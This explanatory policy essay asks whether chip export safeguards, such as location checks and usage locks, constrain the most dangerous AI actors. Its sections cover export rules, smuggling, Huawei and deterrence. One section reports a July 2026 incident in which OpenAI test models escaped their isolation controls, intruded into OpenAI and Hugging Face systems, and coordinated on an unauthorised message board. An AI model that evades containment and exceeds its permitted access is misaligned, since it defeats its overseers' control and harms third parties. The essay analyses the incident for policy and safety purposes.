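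Suppose that officials value a sale at B and believe that diversion would do harm H, with probability d. They should approve the sale when

B > d × H

If B is $1 billion, H is $5 billion and d is 30%, the expected harm is $1.5 billion and officials should refuse the sale. If a location check reduces d to 10%, the expected harm falls to $500 million and they should approve it. Even a check that can be beaten is enough if it lowers d enough to change the decision, but officials have to be roughly right about the size of the reduction. If they overestimate it, they could approve sales they should refuse.

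Once the chips are in use, the buyer's need for more of them gives the seller leverage. If the world's computing capacity keeps growing 2.6 times a year, a buyer with 88,000 H100e must acquire another 507,000, almost six times its original holding, to keep the same share two years later. A state that broke the locks on all its chips and lost its supply of new ones as a result would keep full control of its 88,000 H100e, but its share of the world total would fall by about 85% in two years.

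If capacity grew only 1.5 times a year, the buyer would need another 110,000 H100e over the two years to keep its share, which would otherwise fall by 56%. The leverage also shrinks if the buyer runs short of money, because a state that cannot afford the next cluster has less reason to fear being denied it. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI. A state that mainly wants to run existing models may also think the chips it has are enough.

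A seller can threaten to stop sales without any safeguard, but a safeguard provides evidence of when to carry out the threat. That evidence matters more than how long the lock takes to break, because a state that could forge its chips' replies could hide what it had done and keep buying chips. For rich buyers, designers should therefore put more effort into protecting the keys that sign location replies and making tampering visible than into making a lock last for years.

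Washington must also be willing to stop selling chips. It has commercial reasons to keep selling, and BIS (2026) describes American policy as promoting the worldwide use of American technology for legitimate purposes. A Gulf ruler might reasonably guess that one violation would lead to only a reprimand and a delayed shipment.

Burga would not extend conditional export to China or Russia, because a motivated state might defeat the safeguards. The Bureau of Industry and Security has since gone further than Burga proposed. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the approval of some chip sales to China, on conditions that include capping each product's shipments to China at half its American sales and requiring buyers to screen remote users. Once the chips arrive, American officials have to rely on the buyer's account of who uses them.

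### The AI Diffusion Framework and what replaced it

The Biden administration came close to making conditional export a worldwide policy. In January 2025, days before leaving office, it issued the AI Diffusion Framework, a rule that divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies and partners could import advanced chips fairly freely, while countries such as China and Russia faced full restrictions. Most countries fell in between, each with a national allocation of about 50,000 H100 equivalents, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*.

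Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the rule was meant to give the largest clusters to countries and companies that accepted security measures. A data-centre operator in a middle-tier country could exceed the national limit by becoming a "validated end user". The operator had to be able to show that its chips had not left the country, and the rule named timing-based location checks as one possible way to do so. CSIS warned that operators with this status might have to disclose trade secrets to the American government and give up business with China.

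Small orders were the weak point in the national allocations. A company in a middle-tier country could import up to 1,700 H100-equivalent chips a year, worth about $42.5 million, without a licence and without their counting towards the country's allocation. Thirty shell companies, each costing a few thousand dollars to set up, could therefore have imported 51,000 chips in a year, more than the country's whole allocation. CSIS noted that BIS relied largely on buyers to report how much of the allowance they had used.

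Burga wanted to reduce the allowance to 200 chips per company in countries at high risk of diversion, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Companies could still import the full 1,700 if the chips had a "High Security" certificate. Location checks could qualify chips for the certificate 60 days after the rule was published, and methods of slowing misused chips could do so after ten months. Thirty shell companies could then have obtained 6,000 unsecured chips. They could have bought 51,000 secured ones, but each of those would have had to either keep proving its location or slow down sharply when misused.

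The framework never took effect in practice. In May 2025, after protests from industry and American allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026, when it introduced the new licensing rules for South-East Asia and remote access.

| | AI Diffusion Framework, January 2025 | Rules since November 2026 |
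|---|---|---|
| Countries that need licences | All but 18, with exceptions for small orders and approved data centres | About 40 already covered, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
| National limit | About 50,000 H100e in the middle tier | None |
| Small orders | 1,700 H100e a year per company without a licence | No such allowance |
| Easier access for | Data centres that could prove where their chips were | American companies in the five new countries, and preapproved buyers in the Emirates |

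The count of about 40 countries comes from Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The new rules closed the shell-company gap in the countries that need licences, but abolished the validated end-user programme, which Burga had considered the most concrete example of conditional export. Katten notes that American companies in the five newly listed countries qualify by filing monthly reports. Easier access therefore now depends on who owns a chip rather than on proof from the chip itself. Analysts quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) expect American companies to gain ground in Malaysia as a result.

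The change weakens one of Burga's best arguments. Burga proposed tightening the rules for ordinary chips and leaving them unchanged for secured ones, so even if every safeguard failed, no more chips would go abroad than before. In a country where every non-American buyer now needs a licence, rewarding secured chips would mean loosening the rules, so a failed safeguard would do additional harm. BIS can limit this risk because it reviews licences one by one. It could require location checks from one buyer for a year and approve a larger order only if the chips kept responding to the checks.

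Burga's precedent is BIS's 2016 decision to exempt some sensitive data from export rules if companies encrypted it to a high standard. The large American cloud companies adopted that standard and now advertise it. This gives some reason to think similar incentives could work for chips, but little evidence that the locks would be secure, because customers want their data to stay encrypted, whereas the owner of a locked chip may want the lock to fail.

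### Sovereignty and mistrust

States may refuse safeguards that give a foreign government power over machines on their own soil. Ansari points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency operates with its members' consent and cannot switch off a reactor from abroad. Usage locks would give the United States more power over every importer's data centres than the agency has over reactors. States could make the same complaint about Belfield's proposed agreement, under which only countries with approved AI regulation could import advanced chips. Belfield writes that the Emirates and Saudi Arabia "could chafe" at it, and expects critics to compare it with the nuclear treaty's division between countries that may have weapons and countries that may not.

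Malaysia's reaction to the November 2026 rules shows how a lesser state objects. Its second finance minister said on 25 November that "we will comply". Six days later Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rules for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Malaysia had little chance to object beforehand because the Commerce Department imposed the rules without prior notice or public comment, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

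Anwar's complaint was about investors, not chip features. Location checks might suit Malaysia better than the present rules, because a data centre now has to tell its American suppliers who owns its customers, whereas a timed reply shows only where a chip is, to within tens to hundreds of miles according to Burga. A government worried about its sovereignty could also run some of the timing servers itself and see the results at the same time as Washington.

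This reply doesn't work for usage locks. Several governments could share the power to withhold licences, so that none could shut down a chip alone, but Ansari notes that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail. The Chip Security Act's bar on compulsory kill switches would avoid the problem. A rich importer might still accept a lock in return for chips it could not otherwise buy, much as Gulf companies accepted security and reporting conditions. It already relies on Nvidia for signed firmware and new chips, so the lock would increase an existing dependence.

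### Buying from Huawei instead

A buyer that dislikes American conditions could turn to Huawei. If enough buyers did, the United States would lose sales and leverage. Burga accepts that broad restrictions create room for foreign competitors. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which controls speed up the rival country's own innovation if they are too strict and let smuggling continue if they are too lax.

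So far Huawei cannot supply many foreign customers. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall from just under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to about 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. But 4% of Nvidia's output is a lot for a small country. If Nvidia makes half of the roughly 30 million H100e that the industry would add in 2026 at recent growth rates, 4% is 600,000 H100e, more than three times the two Gulf approvals combined. Beijing could therefore equip one or two favoured buyers, but it would have to take the chips from Chinese companies, which are short of computing power themselves.

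American pressure also makes Huawei's chips risky to buy. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project based on Huawei's Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the statement within a day. A state that designed its own chips would need a foreign factory to make them. Under the November 2026 rules, factories need a licence to deliver certain advanced chips if the designer is outside a list of trusted countries and BIS has not approved it. Holland & Knight notes that the list excludes Israel, so even a close American partner with a strong chip industry faces delays.

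The threat to buy from Huawei is therefore weak for now, especially for buyers who want frontier-scale clusters. A smaller buyer who only wants to run existing models could manage with fewer and slower chips. The threat would be stronger if Huawei obtained enough memory or if American rules became so unpredictable that buyers paid extra to avoid them. The United States announced terms of access for middle-tier buyers in January 2025, abandoned them in May and replaced them eighteen months later. Such a buyer might reasonably want a second supplier, whatever safeguards the chips contain.

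## Whether the most dangerous actors are the ones left unconstrained

A safeguard that stops smugglers, companies and lesser states could work as intended and still leave the world about as dangerous as before, if the worst harm came from the strongest powers or from people who need hardly any chips.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, divides AI's threats to national security into rival states, terrorists and other rogue actors, and AI systems that escape human control. Proposals to limit the spread of advanced chips, such as Belfield's, add a fourth danger, that many more states could build frontier models. These four dangers come from different actors and require very different amounts of computing power.

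### Terrorists and criminals

In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a similar group could do far more harm with a capable AI system, which could give its members step-by-step instructions for designing and spreading a pathogen. The argument depends on AI helping attackers more than defenders. A virus can spread faster than anyone can develop a treatment, and operators of power grids and water systems often leave known software flaws unrepaired for years. *Superintelligence Strategy* accepts that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is easier to defend.

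In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them. If all of that $1,000 went on renting H100s at $2 an hour, it would buy 500 chip-hours, or about two and a half days on an eight-chip server.

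Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its learned parameters. A criminal can run a copy without a Z.ai account and retrain it to stop refusing requests. How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the lag since January had averaged four months, or 8 points on its index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October, the lag in hacking skills was six to seven months.

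The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public and private tests and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The gap could also be overstated, according to the post, because the outside companies that host open models may run them badly. But even if the true gap in hacking were twice Epoch's figure, a criminal would wait only about a year for what a leading laboratory has today.

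No chip safeguard would catch someone who rents eight chips for a weekend. Neither would the American rule on remote access, which applies only from roughly 760 H100s. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that secretly training a frontier model would take many compromised chips, but a few are enough to fine-tune or run a model in a forbidden way, and one might be enough to steal a model.

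Safeguards could delay misuse if they slowed the companies that publish open-weight models, and the best of these models are mostly Chinese. But training them takes relatively little computing power. Epoch estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used 5.8×10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, a leading open-weight model released in January 2026. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would do that in about 17 days, and China has the equivalent of several million H100s. Moonshot also needed chips for experiments, so a severe shortage might delay such models further, but it would be unlikely to prevent them.

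### A rival power's armed forces and frontier AI

American and Chinese officials each see the other's country as the rival power. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists weapons that advanced AI might give to whichever country develops it first, including a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure, sensors that can find nuclear submarines, and defences that stop an enemy's missiles. With enough of these, one state could dominate all the others.

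Inventing such weapons would presumably take models at or beyond the frontier. If training compute has kept growing at its long-run rate, a frontier run in mid-2026 needs about 400,000 H100s for five months. Using finished models takes far less compute, and a government can requisition chips from companies in its own territory. One per cent of the 2.8 million H100 equivalents that ChinaTalk estimated for China in April 2026 would be 28,000, enough to run many copies of a good model for planning, hacking or sorting intelligence. A general chip shortage in China would therefore affect chatbots and video generators before it affected the armed forces.

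Partial safeguards can't control chips that the United States or China already holds and is willing to open. An agreement between the two would need something closer to flexHEG, a sealed device meant to resist tampering even by states. American export safeguards don't limit American military AI, the danger that worries Beijing.

### An accident at a leading laboratory

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on hacking tasks, with controls meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got round the controls by exploiting flaws in shared infrastructure, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model, similar in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol and running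 with reduced safeguards.

METR, an independent institute that tests AI systems, found that about 700 agents (copies of a model working on their own) attacked Hugging Face over six days. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that some 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board while trying to work out how to get past a common hacking test. METR and Redwood Research, which took part in the review, examined only the events of 7 to 13 July because OpenAI had limited them to that week, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But the behaviour had started more than two months earlier. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI called the breach a failure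 of alignment (the models were pursuing something other than what their developers wanted) as much as of security.

The intrusion did much less harm than the catastrophes described in *Superintelligence Strategy*, but it complicates the view that dangerous AI comes from hostile actors using smuggled chips. OpenAI was entitled to use its chips. They would have passed a location check, their seals would have been intact, and they would have had a valid licence for a usage lock. A signed record of how much they had computed would probably have looked normal too.

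The safeguards on offer check who has a chip, where it is and how much it computes, and the intrusion broke no rule about any of these. OpenAI's strength had nothing to do with this, since even a weak safeguard would probably bind an American company that rents its chips and has a great deal to lose.

Aarne and Petrie propose that chips could also verify whether a laboratory follows agreed safety norms when it trains and tests models. FlexHEG's second processor could in principle refuse to run a dangerous test unless certain conditions were met, but someone would first have to write those conditions precisely enough for a processor to check. OpenAI already had a rule that the models should stay offline, and it failed because of flaws in ordinary software that the chip might never have detected. Models that can find such flaws might also look for them in the safeguard's firmware, which would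 make the AI system another kind of attacker, already inside the owner's network.

A Chinese laboratory could have a similar accident. American regulators could not inspect the laboratory, and any safeguard on its chips would have to work even against a government that might prefer to hide the accident.

### Frontier capability in many more states

Belfield projected in 2024 that a frontier run in 2030 could take 2×10^29 operations, tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power. The 88,000 H100-equivalents in either Gulf approval would take about 180 years to complete it. At that scale, the cost would keep out nearly every state even without safeguards.

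Staying a little behind the best models takes much less compute. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch's index, slightly above the 147.4 of xAI's Grok 4, which came out just over six months earlier and took about 86 times as much compute to train. Epoch calls its compute figure for Grok 4 speculative, and the uncertainty in the two scores is much larger than the difference between them. OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 150, took about 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative too. A cluster at the threshold of the American remote-access rule could complete a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's in a little over seven months, and the chips covered by either Gulf approval could do it in two days.

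Part of the saving comes from copying stronger models, so a state would need access to one, and it would need engineers as good as Moonshot's. The proposal relies on frontier AI continuing to need huge amounts of compute, and Belfield acknowledges that the case for it would be much weaker if better algorithms, or better ways of training across scattered sites, removed that need.

Safeguards affect these states because the states depend on future chip deliveries. But no safeguard stops a Gulf state from downloading Kimi K2.5 and running it on chips it bought lawfully.

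### Which of these actors the safeguards reach

| Danger | Who would cause it | Compute it takes | Do safeguards that fail only against top powers reach that actor? | Would unbreakable safeguards do better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist or criminal misuse | A small group, or one skilled person | A few chips, bought or rented, to run an open-weight model | No, because the group needs too few chips | Hardly |
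| A rival power's military and frontier AI | The government of a top power and the companies that supply it | Hundreds of thousands of H100e to train at the frontier, thousands to use the result | Only indirectly, by cutting off chips that arrive through smugglers | Yes, if both powers agreed to use them |
| Loss of control or a grave accident | A leading developer, American or Chinese | Probably frontier scale; the five leading American developers each used 0.6 to 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 | Yes for American developers, but the safeguards don't check for this | Only with a safety rule that a chip could verify |
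| Spread of frontier capability to many states | Rich lesser states | 10,000 H100s for 17 days to train a model some months behind; about 400,000 for five months to train at the mid-2026 frontier | Yes for large clusters, no for downloaded models | A little |

The safeguards' weakness against top powers is decisive only for the danger in the second row. A perfect safeguard would be no better at finding a criminal with eight chips, and OpenAI's accident did not involve an attack on a chip. If safeguards fall short on the first and third dangers, it will be because they control the wrong thing, and years of work on stronger enclosures wouldn't fix that.

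### What the critic gets right

The table mostly supports the criticism that partial safeguards constrain weaker actors but not the strongest ones. The safeguards clearly reduce only one of the four dangers, the spread of frontier capability to lesser states. This danger is arguably the least urgent, because most of those states want data centres for business and have shown no sign of wanting to attack anyone.

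The critic can also argue that safeguards could make one danger worse. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns of a state that gains a "strategic monopoly" and imposes its terms on the rest of the world, possibly for good. Safeguards that ration chips everywhere except in the two strongest countries make it a little more likely that one of those two will gain such a monopoly, because they limit countries such as Britain, Japan or India that could otherwise act as a check. The effect is probably small, since those countries have so few large clusters today.

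This criticism assumes that a top power makes all its own chips. The United States nearly does, if you count its allies' factories, but China does not.

### Smugglers as a top power's suppliers

Safeguards that work only against weak actors can also constrain a strong one that gets chips through weaker ones. Smuggled chips made up about a third of the computing power inside China at the end of 2025, and they came through front companies that a location check would have had a good chance of exposing. A Chinese state laboratory can open any chip it has, but it can't get chips through a seller in Singapore that Nvidia has stopped supplying.

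Whether China could unlock chips at scale matters most for usage locks. If the state wanted to break them, they would probably not hold for long, given the prices Chinese dealers were asking for chips in late 2026. Location checks are harder to defeat in bulk, because a front company can stay in business only if someone has the secret key of every chip that has left the country. China could probably extract a few hundred keys by hand, but a large front company moves tens of thousands of chips.

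The loss of smuggled chips would set China back by a number of months that depends on how fast its computing power is growing. If China loses a share s of its supply and the rest grows by a factor g each year, the delay in years is

delay = ln(1 ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ ln(g)

Chinese officials say that capacity grew 146% in the year to September 2026, so g, the yearly growth factor, is about 2.5. At that rate, losing a third of the compute in the country would put China back about five months. ChinaTalk's April estimates put the smuggled share at only 16% if the total also includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which would make the delay a little over two months. Losing the rented chips as well would make the delay about ten months. The delay stays the same from year to year as long as smugglers would have kept supplying the same share.

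These figures may understate the effect on the best Chinese models. Epoch AI estimates that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newest generation, which Chinese developers value most for training. But smuggled chips are harder to use in very large clusters. A delay of a few months is worth having if the lead is only about six months, but it doesn't stop a top power from competing.

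### Whether Chinese chips would replace them

Stopping smugglers would achieve little if China's own factories could replace the smuggled chips. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that they could. As of July 2025, Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, was about a third as fast at arithmetic as Nvidia's B200. Fewer than half of the chips made by SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, reportedly worked, compared with 90% at TSMC. Huawei's software crashed often and was poorly documented, so ByteDance and Tencent planned to run models on Huawei chips and save their Nvidia chips for training.

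In tests by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, Huawei's 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers brought in 480,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) in 2025, and replacing them would take about 800,000 910Cs. Huawei was aiming to make 400,000 Ascend chips that year, including the weaker 910B, and Chinese companies were already using all it could deliver. Output has grown since, and Huawei may make about 600,000 H100e in 2026. That doesn't help the reply's critics much, because Huawei's output is limited by its supply of foreign machinery and memory, so it can't make more chips simply because smugglers deliver fewer.

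Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that keeping American chips out of China forces Chinese rivals to innovate, The Korea Times reports. That may be right over ten years, but it is a weak prediction for the next two or three unless Huawei finds a new source of memory.

Some "domestic" chips were also diverted. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC made more than 2 million silicon dies for the Ascend 910B for Huawei's shell companies, after American rules had forbidden it. TSMC says it followed all the rules and reported the matter itself. A safeguard inside Nvidia's chips would not stop this kind of diversion, because the dies were not Nvidia's, but customer checks at the factory might.

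### Whether licensed sales would replace them

Washington could replace the smuggled chips by approving exports. The Commerce Department approved 879,000 less advanced chips for Chinese buyers between December 2025 and May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million they had requested, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The chips were Nvidia's H200, which does about as much arithmetic as an H100, and a similar AMD model. In six months, officials therefore approved more computing power than Epoch thinks smugglers delivered in two years. Almost a third of the approved chips, 272,000, were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, which the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military.

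Few of these chips seem to have arrived. Buyers had received none by May, and in July a Commerce official said shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia later said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*. Beijing can also block imports. In 2025 it restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 soon after Washington had allowed exports to resume.

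The H20 episode is also the best evidence that buyers switch between legal and smuggled chips. Washington required licences for the H20 from April 2025, and the Financial Times found that more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China illegally over the next three months. When Washington relented in July, black-market demand appeared to fall. Epoch is unsure whether it recovered after Beijing's restrictions.

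If all 879,000 approved chips were delivered, China would gain more chips than it would lose from a complete halt to smuggling, though they would be a generation older than the best smuggled ones. The first reply to the critic therefore holds only while the American government approves few chip sales to China. If the government spent years building safeguards against smugglers and then approved sales on this scale, it would have worked to stop the smaller of the two flows.

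If a court struck down the American rule of November 2026, renting more chips abroad would be the easiest substitute, because the customer takes no risk at customs.

### Deterrence for the strong and denial for the weak

*Superintelligence Strategy* answers the critic differently, by giving chip safeguards a narrower role. It proposes restraining great powers by influencing their intentions, and terrorists and rogue states by limiting their capabilities. Chip safeguards serve the second purpose, along with keeping model weights secret and stopping public AI services from helping terrorists. On this view, it is no objection that China could defeat a safeguard, because other means are supposed to restrain China.

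The other means are threats of sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one power tried to build an AI system that would let it dominate the rest, its rivals would disable the project before it finished. They could begin by spying, then covertly corrupt the training run, then launch cyberattacks on the cooling or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. Each power knows this and so doesn't try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the strongest states are already in this position, because no one can defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles and building one underground would take years longer.

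The paper makes a similar compromise about stolen models. It regards protecting model weights from a rival superpower as implausible, but recommends protecting them from terrorists and disloyal employees. Trying to keep out the strongest spies would take years of extreme effort and drive away the foreign researchers, many of them Chinese, on whom American laboratories depend.

Dividing the work in this way is sensible, but each half has a gap. For terrorists, the paper relies heavily on an analogy between advanced chips and enriched uranium. It cites a correlation of more than 95% between the compute used to train a model and its test scores, across fifteen orders of magnitude. Over so wide a range, even a correlation that high allows two models with about the same score to differ in training compute by 11 or 86 times, and such differences determine how many actors can train a dangerous model.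 The compute needed to reach a given score can fall by that much in half a year, which weakens the analogy, since the uranium needed for a bomb does not.

Another difference from uranium is that AI models can be downloaded. The paper recognises this, and says that releasing the weights of a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing them. It proposes an international ban on publishing any model as good as an expert virologist. Without such a ban, chip safeguards do almost nothing about terrorism. They would matter more with one, because terrorists would then have to steal a model or train their own, and training takes thousands of chips. The ban would need China's consent, since Chinese companies publish most of the best open-weight models, so the half of the strategy meant to deal with weaker actors also depends on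 an agreement with a strong power.

Deterrence is aimed at bids for dominance that rivals can see coming, which are only part of the danger it is supposed to cover. An ordinary military use of AI, such as better targeting, would seldom justify sabotage that might start a war. The threat of sabotage doesn't help with accidents either, because nobody intends them. The paper's remedies for loss of control, which include isolating the models and monitoring them, are closer to what OpenAI was attempting in July, and OpenAI's isolation failed.

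The arrangement is also untested in a crisis. Rivals must agree on which projects are unacceptable, detect them in time and believe each other's threats. Chip tracking would help with detection, and the paper suggests that the powers might one day share an off-switch for dangerous projects. But that switch would have to work against the powers themselves, which is the standard that partial safeguards were meant to avoid.

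The two halves support each other in one respect. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that deterrence works only among states that act rationally, and that it would lose much of its value if rogue regimes or extremists acquired large stocks of chips. Partial safeguards are well suited to preventing that, because such regimes have few chips and little ability to open them. The weak point is resale from China, where dealers in Shenzhen already sell to Russian and Iranian buyers. The paper hopes that Beijing would come to see this as its own problem, as Washington did after the Soviet collapse, when American money helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons. Beijing has so far left the dealers alone, and has little reason to act against them while it depends on the same trade for its own chips.
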